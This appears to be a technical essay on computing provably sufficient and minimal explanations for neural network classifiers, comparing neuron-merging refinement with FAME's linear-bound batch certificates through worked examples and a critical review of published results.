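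These are robustness queries, in which every pixel is free to vary. When an explanation method starts its search, nearly all the features are fixed, so the intervals are narrower and the method can probably merge more neurons.

Bassan and colleagues report the average time per query for different shares of neurons kept. They don't give a unit for these times, but they use seconds elsewhere in the paper.

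| Share of neurons kept | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.35 | 1.89 |
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.55 | 4.73 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 9.27 |
| 70% | 0.22 | 0.93 | 12.97 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.93 | 15.68 |

Reducing the network from 90% to 10% of its neurons makes a query about eight times as fast on GTSRB, but only about three times as fast on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the speedup comes below 50%, probably because that network uses ReLU neurons, while the other two use sigmoid neurons. If about half of the ReLU neurons output zero throughout the box, the method deletes them regardless of the target size, so a target of 90% gives much the same network as a target of 50%.

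Trying a smaller network first saves time only if it settles enough queries. Suppose we try each query with 10% of the neurons and, if that fails, repeat it with 90%. If the average times hold whether or not the first attempt succeeds, this saves time overall on GTSRB when the first attempt settles more than 1.89/15.68, or about 12%, of the queries. The threshold is about 32% on MNIST and about 38% on CIFAR-10.

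## Refining the merged network until each feature is settled

A heavily merged network saves time on the queries it settles and wastes time on the rest, so an explanation method needs a rule for when to restore neurons. Bassan and colleagues add such a rule to the one-at-a-time search:

1. Let S contain every feature.
2. Take the next feature i, and build a merged network for the box in which i and all the features outside S are free.
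3. Check whether S without i is sufficient for the merged network. If it is, remove i from S and go on to the next feature.
4. Otherwise, take a candidate counterexample from the failed check and run the original network on it.
5. If the original network predicts a different class, the counterexample is genuine. Keep i in S for good and go on to the next feature.
6. If the original network still predicts the same class, the candidate is spurious. Restore some of the merged neurons and return to step 3.
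7. After the last feature, return S.

A candidate is an input in the box at which the merged network allows another class to score as high as the predicted one. Testing a candidate takes one run of the original network.

In the experiments, the merged network starts with 10% of the original neurons, and each refinement adds another 10 percentage points. At 100%, it is the original network. After freeing a feature, the algorithm tests the next one starting with the network size that just worked. Every freed feature enlarges the box, so a network that was too coarse for one feature will probably be too coarse for the next.

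The failed check determines only whether to restore neurons, not which ones, unlike in the general scheme of Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues. The fixed schedule determines how many to restore.

### Finishing the small example

On the small network at (1,1,1), the search had freed x3 with all three hidden neurons merged. If we also try to free x1, the merged network's output ranges are [2, 5] for A and [0.5, 3.5] for B, which overlap. Because every hidden neuron is merged, the output no longer depends on the input, so any point in the box can be the candidate counterexample. Suppose the verifier returns (0,1,1). At that point the original network gives A = 3 and B = 1.5, so it still predicts A and the candidate is spurious.

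We now restore h1 and h2 and leave h3 merged. With x2 fixed at 1, h3 lies in [1, 2], so

margin ≥ h1 − h2 + 1 − 0.5
= (2x1 + 1) − (2x1 + x3) + 0.5
= 1.5 − x3

Since x3 is at most 1, the margin is at least 0.5, and x1 can go.

Only x2 is left to check. With all three features free, h3 lies in [0, 2], and the same calculation gives a lower bound of x2 − x3 − 0.5. This falls to −1.5 when x2 is 0 and x3 is 1, so the verifier might return (1,0,1). The original network gives A = 3 and B = 3.5 on that input, so the counterexample is genuine and x2 stays in the explanation, which is {x2}, as before.

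| Feature tested | Neurons kept | Guaranteed margin | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | none | 0.5 | none | free x3 |
| x1 | none | −1.5 | (0,1,1), spurious | restore h1 and h2 |
| x1 | h1, h2 | 0.5 | none | free x1 |
| x2 | h1, h2 | −1.5 | (1,0,1), genuine | keep x2 |

The search took four checks instead of three, but none of them used the full network.

The outputs of h1 and h2 both rise with x1, and their effects on the margin cancel only if the verifier tracks both. Restoring any one neuron leaves the guaranteed margin at −1.5. Restoring h1 and h3 also leaves it at −1.5, and restoring h2 and h3 raises it only to −0.5. A schedule that restored either of those pairs would have had to go back to the full network. The verifier also has to use linear bounds or zonotopes, because plain interval propagation would give overlapping score ranges however many neurons we restored.

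A spurious candidate doesn't show that the explanation can omit the feature. If the verifier had returned (0,1,1) when we tested x2, the original network would have predicted A, and the algorithm would have restored h3 unnecessarily. Spurious candidates never make the explanation wrong, but they can waste a lot of time.

### Restoring neurons without losing proofs

One would expect a larger merged network to be at least as precise as a smaller one, but this isn't guaranteed if the two merge different neurons. Take the box with x2 fixed at 1 again, and compare two merged networks at the input (0,1,0):

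- If we keep only h2, B is exactly 0.5 and A lies in [2, 5]. The margin is at least 1.5.
- If we keep h1 and h3, A is exactly 2 but B lies in [0.5, 3.5]. The margin could be as low as −1.5.

The second network keeps twice as many neurons and is much less precise at this input. Bassan and colleagues therefore let a refined network merge only neurons that the coarser network had already merged. Refinement then removes sources of error and adds none, so for every input z in the box

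original scores at z ∈ refined output at z ⊆ coarse output at z

If a set of features is sufficient for the coarse network, it is also sufficient for the refined network and the original. The refined output is a subset of the coarse output, and both contain the original scores. So if the predicted class has the highest score in every combination in the coarse output, it also does in the refined output and in the original network. Restoring neurons therefore never invalidates an earlier proof, and the algorithm doesn't need to retest features it has already freed.

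Minimality passes in the opposite direction, from the original network to the coarse one. Suppose that S is sufficient for all three networks and minimal for the original. If we could drop a feature from S on the coarse network, the smaller set would also be sufficient for the original, which contradicts the minimality of S there. So S is minimal for the coarse network too. However, a set that is minimal for the coarse network may not be minimal for the original. In the small example, {x1, x2} is minimal for the network with every hidden neuron merged, because we can't prove on that network that either feature can be dropped, but {x2} is enough for the original network.

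Bassan and colleagues also state that the explanation from a refined network is a subset of the one from the coarser network. This is true if the finer search starts from the coarser explanation, but separate searches can return explanations where neither contains the other. Consider the classifier "x1 or (x2 and x3)" with all three features equal to 1, and suppose that a coarse abstraction is too imprecise to prove that x1 can be freed, but can prove it for x2 and x3 when x1 is fixed. Testing the features in the order x1, x2, x3, the coarse search returns {x1}. An exact search in the same order returns {x2, x3}, as before, which is not a subset of {x1} and happens to be larger.

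The algorithm avoids this problem because it settles each feature before moving on. If every check that fails on a merged network leads either to a genuine counterexample or to a check on the original network, the algorithm makes the same decision about each feature as the ordinary one-at-a-time search, and so returns the same set.

An appendix describes the schedule a little differently, with the algorithm switching to a larger share once it can't free any more features at the current one. An implementation that postponed difficult features this way would change the traversal order, so its final set could differ from the ordinary search's, but it would still be sufficient.

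### How many checks refinement adds

Bassan and colleagues bound the running time by

O((n + ξ) · max_t)

where n is the number of features, ξ is the number of extra checks after refinements, and max_t is the longest time that any single check takes. The O means that the bound holds up to a constant factor. In the small example n is 3 and ξ is 1.

The ordinary search takes at most n · max_t, so this bound doesn't guarantee a faster search. A finer schedule tends to increase ξ and, according to Bassan and colleagues, typically reduces max_t because coarse networks can handle more of the features. But if even one feature needs the full network, max_t is at least the time for that check, however quickly the algorithm settles the others. The case for the method therefore depends on its typical running time.

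Features that the algorithm frees contribute to ξ very differently from features that have to stay. When the algorithm frees a feature after some refinements, the next feature starts at the larger share. Going from 10% to 100% takes nine steps, so the freed features together can cause at most nine refinements over the whole run. A feature that has to stay doesn't raise the starting share and can cause up to nine refinements by itself, if every candidate before the last is spurious.

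In the same experiments, the average query times for the nine checks from 10% to 90% add up to about 80 seconds on GTSRB, compared with 16 seconds for one check at 90%. On MNIST they add up to about 1.6 seconds, compared with 0.25. The method therefore depends on finding genuine counterexamples early. It would probably help to search for one by gradient descent on the original network before building any merged network, since finding one settles the feature at once.

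### Time saved on images

Bassan and colleagues compared their algorithm with the ordinary one-at-a-time search on 100 images per dataset. Both used the verifier CORA, a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich that propagates zonotopes through the network, and tested the least sensitive pixels first. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks come from the verification contest. Bassan and colleagues trained the GTSRB network themselves, to 84.8% accuracy.

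| Dataset | Hidden layers | Radius ε | Ordinary search | With refinement | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 fully connected, 200 sigmoid neurons each | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 convolutional and 2 fully connected, ReLU | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 36% |
| GTSRB | 2 convolutional and 1 fully connected, sigmoid | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 56% |

These figures are averages per explanation. Explaining one traffic sign took six and a half hours with the ordinary search and still took almost three with refinement.

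Most of the time saved comes from features that the algorithm settles using small networks. A network with 10% of the neurons is precise enough at the start of the search, but the algorithm needs a larger network as more pixels become free. On MNIST, the search averages 0.16 seconds per pixel, including repeated checks, about as long as a single check on a network with 40% of the neurons.

Both searches used the same verifier, networks and order, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The absolute times vary more between experiments. Refinement took 122 seconds on MNIST here, but 90 and 95 seconds in two later experiments, apparently with the same settings. The differences between the two searches are larger than this variation, but I wouldn't read much into a gap of a few percentage points between datasets.

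Bassan and colleagues say that the advantage becomes more pronounced on larger models with more nonlinear activations. Their own results on three CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes don't clearly support this:

| Network | Ordinary search | With refinement | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 472 s | 335 s | 29% |
| Medium | 1,045 s | 781 s | 25% |
| Large | 1,953 s | 1,383 s | 29% |

The time saved grows with the size of the network, but the proportion saved hardly changes. Three networks from the same benchmark are too few to establish whether this pattern holds generally.

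### Smaller explanations under a time limit

Bassan and colleagues' conference slides list speed and "significantly smaller explanations" as advantages of the method. The evidence for smaller explanations comes from runs that they stopped after 100 seconds on MNIST, 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on GTSRB. The table gives the average number of pixels still in the explanation at that point, and includes searches that used one fixed share throughout and never restored any neurons.

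| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| With refinement | 204 | 308 | 231 |
| Ordinary search | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Fixed share of 10% | 507 | 851 | 502 |
| Fixed share of 20% | 421 | 806 | 705 |
| Fixed share of 30% | 340 | 687 | 605 |
| Fixed share of 50% | 286 | 346 | 393 |
| Fixed share of 70% | 326 | 312 | 293 |
| Fixed share of 90% | 373 | 311 | 334 |

The first two rows differ only because one search is faster. Both would reach the same set if they ran to the end, but at the time limit the slower one has tested fewer pixels and so has a larger explanation. On MNIST, the ordinary search takes 208 seconds for 784 pixels, or 0.265 seconds each, so it can test about 377 in 100 seconds. Even if it frees all of them, 407 remain in the explanation, which is close to the reported average of 408.7. In the experiments without a time limit, the average explanation with the same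 radius and order had 153 pixels.

A time limit is realistic, and someone who can wait only 100 seconds gets a smaller explanation from the faster method. But the difference in explanation size depends on the limit. Neither method would have freed many features under a very short limit, and the difference would disappear under a long one.

On MNIST, checks at a fixed share of 10% are fast. At the average query time, the search gets through all 784 pixels in about a minute, but it can't certify enough of them. At 90% it can certify more but runs out of time. The best fixed share tested is 50%, which leaves 286 pixels. Refinement leaves 204 because it starts with fast checks and moves to more precise ones when needed. On GTSRB the best fixed share is 70%, and refinement again does clearly better.

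On CIFAR-10, refinement adds very little. A fixed share of 70% or 90% leaves about 311 pixels, compared with 308 with refinement. At the average query times, a complete pass at 70% would take about 950 seconds, while refinement takes 1,181 seconds on average. The CIFAR-10 network is the ReLU network, and most of its gain seems to come from deleting neurons that always output zero, which requires no refinement.

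A further experiment swapped the activation functions:

| Network | Time limit | Ordinary search | With refinement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 20 s | 440 | 380 | 14% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 100 s | 409 | 204 | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, sigmoid | 1,000 s | 577 | 309 | 46% |
| GTSRB, ReLU | 2,000 s | 849 | 701 | 17% |
| GTSRB, sigmoid | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 | 54% |

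In each pair the sigmoid network benefits more. Only the CIFAR-10 pair used the same time limit for both networks, so the other two don't show how much of the difference is due to the activation function. But the pattern fits Ladner and Althoff's finding that a looser tolerance merges many more sigmoid neurons but hardly any more ReLU neurons.

Two of the GTSRB numbers in the paper look like copying errors. For refinement on the sigmoid network, the activation experiment lists 101.7 pixels, but the main results list 230.6. The table above uses 230.6 because 101.7 also appears in the main results as the standard deviation for the ordinary search. The main results also list the same average and standard deviation for the fixed share of 10% as for the ordinary search. The 502 in the 10% row is probably wrong, because a 10% network should leave more pixels than a 20% one, as it does on the other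 two datasets.

### Aircraft taxiing and medical sentences

The method also works for networks that output a number instead of a class. A set of features is then sufficient if fixing them keeps the output within a chosen tolerance δ of its original value:

|f(z) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every permitted z that agrees with x on the fixed features

Bassan and colleagues tested this on TaxiNet, a benchmark based on a system that guides taxiing aircraft using images from a camera on the right wing. Their method took 36 seconds per explanation on average, and the explanations contained 699 features. They compare this time with the 8,815 seconds that Wu, Wu and Barrett reported for VeriX on the same network design, which would make the new method almost 250 times as fast.

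That ratio is a poor measure of refinement's effect because the VeriX time comes from another paper, which used the exact solver Marabou, while CORA only bounds the output. The computers may also have differed. Wu, Wu and Barrett didn't report an explanation size for this network, so it's unclear whether the faster method returned more features. On the image datasets, where both searches ran on CORA, refinement made the search 1.6 to 2.3 times as fast, so most of the difference on TaxiNet probably comes from changing the verifier. Running an ordinary search with CORA on TaxiNet would have shown how much refinement contributed.

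On the medical sentences described earlier, refinement reduced the average time from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds, a small drop compared with the standard deviation of more than 0.2 seconds. Bassan and colleagues attribute the modest gain to the network having few nonlinear activations. Both methods returned explanations of the same average size, as expected when neither runs out of time.

### When the last check proves nothing

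Bassan and colleagues prove by contradiction that their algorithm returns a minimal explanation. They assume that the final set S contains a feature i even though S without i is sufficient. No genuine counterexample can then exist for i, so the algorithm must have kept restoring neurons until it reached the original network. The check must have succeeded there, and the algorithm would have removed i.

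The step about the original network needs a complete verifier. CORA computes an enclosure of the output, which is a set that contains every output the network can produce and usually some it cannot. As Ladner and Althoff explain, zonotopes pass through the linear parts of a network exactly, but at each nonlinear neuron the method fits a straight line to the activation function and adds an interval large enough to cover the error. These errors remain even after refinement has restored every neuron, so a check on the original network can fail even though the set of features is sufficient.

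The modified small network from the section on verifiers is such a case. x1 can be left out of the explanation, but neither linear bounds nor a plain zonotope can prove this, even with no neurons merged. Step 4 finds no genuine counterexample, since none exists, and step 6 has no neurons left to restore. The algorithm as written would never stop, so an implementation has to give up at some point and keep x1, which makes the explanation sufficient but not minimal.

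The claim that refinement and the ordinary search return the same set can also fail when the verifier uses approximate enclosures, because checks on the merged network can occasionally free a feature that checks on the full network can't. For example, if a ReLU neuron's sum s lies between −1 and 1, the best straight-line fit encloses its output in 0.5s + 0.25 ± 0.25, which can be as low as −0.5, while the interval for a merged neuron is [0, 1]. A network with the margin ReLU(s) + 0.25 would therefore pass the check with the neuron merged and fail it with the neuron restored, unless the verifier also used the fact that ReLU is never negative. The resulting set is still sufficient, because every successful check is a valid proof.

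The proofs of sufficiency from these experiments therefore hold, assuming the software is correct, but the explanations may not be minimal. Boumazouza and colleagues are more explicit about this limit in their own work. They call minimality "relative to the verifier" and note that finding a truly minimal explanation still requires a stronger verifier, which takes more computation. An exact solver could in principle do the last checks for the ReLU network, but not for the two sigmoid networks, because the exact methods described earlier don't work for sigmoids.

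Users can see any of this only if the verifier distinguishes "no" from "not determined". Technische Universität München's *CORA v2026* (2025), a later release that can also generate sufficient explanations, fixes a related ambiguity. CORA's test of whether one set contains another used to return "false" both when the answer was no and when the test was inconclusive. It now also returns a certificate that distinguishes the two cases.

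### Stopping before the end

The set S is sufficient at every point in the search, because the algorithm removes a feature only after proving that the remaining ones suffice. A user can therefore stop at any time and still have a provably sufficient set, though it may contain features that further checks would have removed.

In a partial explanation, features with a genuine counterexample will stay however long the search continues, while the others may still be removed. If the algorithm has found counterexamples for 50 pixels after a minute and has not yet tested another 120, the current explanation has 170 pixels and the final one will have between 50 and 170. Displaying all 170 in the same colour would hide which 50 are certain to stay.

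One can also stop refining once a chosen share of the neurons, such as half, has been restored, instead of after a chosen time. This limits the time per check, and the resulting explanation is still proved for the original network but contains more features. The fixed-share results suggest that 50% would often be a reasonable limit. On CIFAR-10, the explanation contained 346 pixels at 50%, compared with 851 at 10% and 311 at 90%.

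Bassan and colleagues suggest that these intermediate explanations also give a more fine-grained interpretation of the prediction. They colour each pixel by the share of neurons in use when the algorithm freed it. In one traffic-sign image, the algorithm could free the red circle around the sign with only 10% of the neurons, and they remark that the circle doesn't seem very important.

I doubt that inference, because the share also depends on how hard the check was and when it took place. In the small example, the algorithm drops x3 from the explanation with every hidden neuron merged, but drops x1 only after restoring two of them. Yet x1 and x3 both cancel out of the margin, so neither influences the decision. If we test x1 first, the check fails on the fully merged network, and we have to restore h1 and h2 at the start. The algorithm then drops x3 at that larger share too, because it doesn't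 return to a smaller network after a success. The colour of x3 would change although the network, the input and the final explanation stayed the same. On real images the algorithm tests the least sensitive pixels first, when the boxes are smallest, so the colours partly reproduce the sensitivity ranking that determined the order.

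## Freeing many features at once with linear bounds

Merging neurons reduces the computation each check needs, but the search still tests one feature at a time. FAME, which Boumazouza and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, keeps every neuron and replaces the network's output with linear bounds. Computing these bounds once can free hundreds of features together.

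### Why separate checks aren't enough

Suppose a network with two classes has a margin of 1.0 on the original input, and four features can lower this margin by at most 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, independently of one another. If a verifier tests each feature with the other three fixed, all four pass, since the margin never falls below 0.1. But when all four vary together, they can lower the margin by 2.3, to −1.3, which changes the class.

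A yes/no answer about each feature leaves out how much of the margin that feature can use up. Linear bounds contain the missing amounts.

### The batch certificate

Let t be the predicted class and i a rival class. For a given set of permitted inputs, CROWN produces a linear function that never exceeds the margin of t over i:

score of t at z − score of i at z ≥ a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₙzₙ + d

The budget for class i is the value of the right-hand side at the original input x. Changing feature j from xⱼ to zⱼ lowers the right-hand side by aⱼ(xⱼ − zⱼ), and the feature's cost is the largest value this can take. For a feature that can move by ε in either direction, the cost is |aⱼ|ε. If only the features in a batch vary, then

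score of t − score of i ≥ budget for i − total cost of the batch for i

so it is safe to free the batch if its total cost is below the budget for every rival class. Boumazouza and colleagues call this test the abstract batch certificate. Their version also accepts a total equal to the budget, which leaves room for a tie between two classes.

The features may interact inside the network, but we can still add up how much freeing each one lowers the linear bound, because the bound stays below the true margin however they interact. The same bound is valid for every batch within the permitted set, so we can compare batches without calling the verifier again.

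In the small network at (1,1,1), with all three features free to range from 0 to 1, the linear bound is 2x2 − 0.5. Freeing x2 can lower this bound by 2, which exceeds the budget of 1.5, while freeing x1 and x3 doesn't lower it at all. The certificate therefore frees x1 and x3 together and leaves {x2} after one bound computation. The one-at-a-time search needed three checks, and the search with merged neurons needed four.

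With two classes there is only one budget, and the best strategy is to free the features that use the least of it first. In the four-feature example, the first two use 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 of the 1.0 available. Any three features would use at least 1.4, so the batch stops at two, and no other choice would free more.

*Leveraging Verification to Enhance Formal Explainable AI for Neural Networks* (Boumazouza, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results for this step. One bound computation freed 286 of 784 MNIST pixels on average, and 176 of 216 inputs to an Airbus network that predicts stresses from loads to estimate aircraft fatigue. The original MNIST pipeline already used attacks and linear bounds before calling an exact solver. Processing features in batches cut its time per explanation from 1,783 to 496 seconds and left the explanation size almost unchanged, at about 111 pixels.

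### One budget for each rival class

With more than two classes, a feature has a separate cost for each rival, and a batch has to fit every budget. Choosing the largest such batch is a multidimensional knapsack problem, like packing as many items as possible under separate limits on weight and volume. The problem is NP-hard, so FAME uses a greedy rule:

1. For each feature, divide its cost for each rival by that rival's budget.
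2. Take the feature whose largest share is smallest.
3. Free it if the batch still fits every budget. Otherwise, set it aside.
4. Repeat until no candidates remain.

Boumazouza and colleagues illustrate the rule with three features and two rivals:

| Feature | Cost for rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost for rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| b | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

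The rule frees c first and then a, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Freeing b would raise the total for rival 1 to 12, so b stays fixed.

The greedy rule can miss the best batch. Suppose both budgets are 10, and three features use (5, 5), (6, 0) and (0, 6). The rule takes the first feature because it uses only 0.5 of each budget, while each of the others uses 0.6 of one. Neither of the others then fits, though those two would have fitted together. The loss was small on four image networks, where the greedy rule left at most about nine more pixels in the explanation than an exact mixed-integer solver did and was 9 to 12 times as fast.

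### Tighter bounds from limiting how many features vary

If every feature can vary, the linear bounds may be loose and the costs much too high. The budget can even be negative, in which case the bounds don't confirm the prediction on the original input and FAME can't free anything. FAME therefore limits how many features may change at once. For a radius ε and a limit m, the permitted inputs are those that differ from x

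- by at most ε in each feature, and
- in at most m features.

The limit doesn't specify which m features change, so the bounds must hold for every choice. But it narrows each neuron's range, because only the m most influential features count towards that range. This leaves fewer neurons unstable and brings the linear bounds closer to the true margin.

A network with one hidden neuron shows the effect. Suppose that

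margin = 0.1 − ReLU(s)

and that s is −1 on the original input. Features x1, x2 and x3 can each raise s by up to 0.2, while x4 and x5 can each raise it by up to 0.6. The neuron lowers the margin, so CROWN replaces it with the upper line from earlier, which runs from (−1, 0) to (u, u), where u is the highest value of s. The budget is 0.1 in every case, and a feature's cost is its effect on s times the slope of the line.

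| Limit m | Highest value of s | Slope | Cost of x1, x2 or x3 | Cost of x4 or x5 | Features freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.089 | 0.267 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.057 | 0.171 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.033 | 0.100 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At m = 1 the neuron always outputs zero, so freeing any one feature has no effect on its output, but the batch can contain only one feature because the bounds don't cover inputs in which two features change. At m = 5 the batch could be larger, but the bounds are too loose. The best limit is m = 2, which frees two of the first three features, such as x1 and x2.

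FAME then recomputes the bounds with x1 and x2 free and at most m of the remaining features changing. With m = 1, the total rise in s is at most 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.0, so s never exceeds zero and FAME can free a third feature. The first round couldn't do this because it had to allow for any three features changing, including both x4 and x5. Once x1 and x2 are known to be free, the bounds have to cover fewer inputs. FAME can't free a fourth feature, so the explanation has two features, which is the minimum for this network.

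The full procedure tries every limit m in each round, keeps the largest batch, and repeats until a round frees no more features. It then tests the remaining features individually with CROWN.

Two details of the published pseudocode would break the guarantee if implemented literally. First, it checks that the batch has at most m features before adding one, so the batch can end up with m + 1. Second, each round starts with an empty batch and the full budget, ignoring how much of the budget earlier rounds used. In the four-feature example, a second round would start with a budget of 1.0, although the first two features already use 0.7 of it. It would then free the feature that uses another 0.7, for a true total of 1.4. The proofs in the appendix account for features freed in earlier rounds, so the error may be only in the pseudocode.

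FAME still depends partly on the order of features, although Boumazouza and colleagues say it eliminates the need for a traversal order. Its greedy rule ranks features by how much freeing each one could reduce the margin, and its final tests of individual features also follow an order. Unlike a fixed order, the ranking changes as the bounds change, but when many features have the same effect on the margin, the choice among them is still arbitrary. For the earlier 784-pixel image with a margin of 10 and a radius of 0.02, the certificate would allow any 499 pixels to be freed in one step.

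### Attacks and exact checks

When the first phase ends, CROWN can't certify that any remaining feature can be freed, so the explanation is minimal relative to that verifier, but some of its features may still be unnecessary. In the modified small network from the section on verifiers, x1 has no effect on the margin when x2 and x3 are fixed at 1. With α = 1, however, freeing x1 lowers the linear bound by 1, which is more than the 0.25 allowed.

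An appendix also warns of a case that can't occur while the bounds stay the same, in which two features fit the budget together even though neither fits alone. One of them would have to use a negative amount of the budget. Leaving a feature unchanged is always permitted and uses none of the budget, so its worst-case use can't be below zero.

The second phase looks for a truly minimal explanation. For each remaining feature, FAME frees that feature along with those already free and runs a quick attack, a one-step version of the gradient search described earlier. If the attack changes the class, the feature has to stay in the explanation. FAME can run these attacks in parallel and keep all such features at once. VeriX+ then uses the exact solver Marabou to test the features for which the attack didn't change the class.

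The linear-bound phase suits the early part of the search, because the bounds get looser as more features become free. Attacks are better suited to the later part, when there are more possible inputs among which to find a counterexample.

### Results on four small networks

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four of the small networks that Wu and colleagues had trained, with the same radii. The comparison therefore doesn't cover the "medium- to large-scale" networks that the abstract mentions. All runs used an Apple M2 Pro processor. The table gives the average number of pixels in the explanation and the average time, all with the greedy rule.

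| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, one round | FAME with refinement | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2, 13.9 s | 448.4, 0.4 s | 225.1, 8.8 s | 224.4, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8, 56.7 s | 190.3, 0.5 s | 122.1, 5.6 s | 113.5, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.4, 56.2 s | 243.2, 1.0 s | 332.7, 5.3 s | 332.7, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.3, 185.0 s | 379.3, 1.4 s | 322.4, 7.4 s | 322.4, 138.1 s |

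Boumazouza and colleagues claim "consistent gains in both explanation size and runtime" in their abstract. The time savings are consistent for the first phase, but FAME's explanations are not always smaller. On the fully connected GTSRB network, they are 6% larger than those from VeriX+.

On that network, refinement also gives a much worse result than a single round, with 333 pixels compared with 243. This shouldn't happen with the published algorithm. Its first round tries every limit m, including no limit, and keeps the largest batch, and later rounds only free more features. The averages may cover different images, or the code may differ from the pseudocode. The running times suggest that the code doesn't try every limit in turn. One round on the fully connected MNIST network takes 0.35 seconds, so trying 784 limits would take more than four minutes, while the whole refinement takes under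 nine seconds. If the code tries only some limits, it could miss the batch that the single round found.

If the 243-pixel sets are sound and come from the same images, they are the best result on this network. Starting from them, VeriX+ would return at most 243 pixels on average, fewer than any method in the table returns.

The MNIST comparison has a different problem. Wu and colleagues reported much smaller explanations for VeriX+ on the same networks:

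| Network | VeriX+, as Wu and colleagues report | VeriX+, as Boumazouza and colleagues report | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 179.5 | 280.2 | 224.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 100.8 | 159.8 | 113.5 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 333.6 | 313.4 | 332.7 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 355.8 | 338.3 | 322.4 |

On GTSRB, the two versions of the baseline give explanations within about 6% of each other in size. On MNIST, the baseline's explanations are more than 50% larger in the FAME experiments than the ones Wu and colleagues published, although both used binary search and the bound-based order. FAME's own explanations are between the two in size. Different images, time limits or software for computing the order could all contribute to the gap. Until someone explains it, the MNIST results are weak evidence that FAME finds smaller explanations.

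### How much faster it is

Boumazouza and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 25 times, based on the convolutional GTSRB network, where FAME took 7.4 seconds and VeriX+ took 185. But the 7.4 seconds cover only FAME's first phase, whereas VeriX+ also tries to prove that none of the remaining features can be removed. With its second phase included, FAME takes 138 seconds, only 25% less than VeriX+ alone.

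The saving for the full process is about 1% on the fully connected MNIST network, 40% on the convolutional one, and 84% on the fully connected GTSRB network, where FAME also returns the larger explanation.

The first phase is still a good choice for someone who only needs a sufficient set. On the convolutional GTSRB network, the extra 131 seconds didn't make the average explanation any smaller.

### What "distance to minimality" measures

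Boumazouza and colleagues define the distance to minimality as the number of features in the first-phase explanation that are absent from the closest minimal one. They report averages of 44.2 for the fully connected MNIST network and 104.1 for the convolutional one. These numbers match a column of their results called "candidate-set", which appears to count the features that the attacks left undecided. The number that VeriX+ then removed is far smaller:

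| Network | Pixels after the first phase | Undecided after the attacks | Removed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 225.1 | 44.2 | 0.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 122.1 | 104.1 | 8.6 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 332.7 | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 322.4 | 219.6 | 0.0 |

The size of the candidate set is therefore an upper bound on the distance, because every feature outside the set has a counterexample and must stay. In the second row, at most 104 of the 122 pixels could be unnecessary. The abstract's term, "worst-case distance", is more accurate. A large value may only mean that the attacks were weak, as on the convolutional GTSRB network, where they left 220 pixels undecided and VeriX+ removed none.

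The last column suggests that the first-phase explanations were already very close to minimal. It doesn't quite prove this, because VeriX+ keeps a feature if the solver returns either a counterexample or "unknown" (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*). Boumazouza and colleagues don't report how many checks ended in "unknown", so some of the 220 pixels may have stayed only because Marabou ran out of time.

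### A residual network

Boumazouza and colleagues also tested ResNet-2B, a network from the verification contest with five convolutional and two fully connected layers. It classifies CIFAR-10 photographs and was trained to resist attacks. They explained its predictions on 100 images at a radius of 2/255, treating each of the 1,024 pixels as one feature, on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. VeriX+ with Marabou consistently timed out or ran out of memory.

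| Stage | Pixels freed | Pixels in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 5.5 | 1,018.5 |
| With refinement | 476.4 | 547.6 |
| Full pipeline | 240.8 | 783.2 |

One round took 51 seconds but freed almost no pixels, because the bounds on a deep network are too loose when many pixels can vary. Refinement freed nearly half the image in 32 minutes, which is the strongest evidence that limiting the number of changes matters.

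The last row is hard to reconcile with the second, because the full pipeline frees half as many pixels even though it adds tests of individual features, which can only free more. Boumazouza and colleagues mention "final safety checks" without describing them, and these may have put some pixels back into the explanation. The averages may also cover different sets of images. The typical explanation contains about half or about three quarters of the image, depending on which figure is right.

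They say these are, to their knowledge, the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture, and they consider exact minimality infeasible there. The timeouts show this only for Marabou. In the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN settled most of its queries on larger residual networks, so a stronger verifier might settle many of the remaining pixels.

### Comparison with merging neurons

FAME and the method by Bassan and colleagues both compute explanations on an abstraction of the network, but they simplify different things:

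| | Merging neurons | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| What the abstraction replaces | Some neurons, with constant intervals | The output, with one linear function per rival class |
| What refinement changes | It restores neurons | It narrows the set of permitted inputs |
| Features freed per successful check | One | Up to several hundred |
| Minimality | For the original network, if the last checks are complete | Relative to CROWN, or exact if VeriX+ settles every remaining feature |

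In the small network, FAME's linear bounds capture the dependence between h1 and h2 from the start, whereas the search with merged neurons had to restore both before it could free x1. When the linear bounds themselves are too loose, restoring neurons helps only if the verifier also splits cases.

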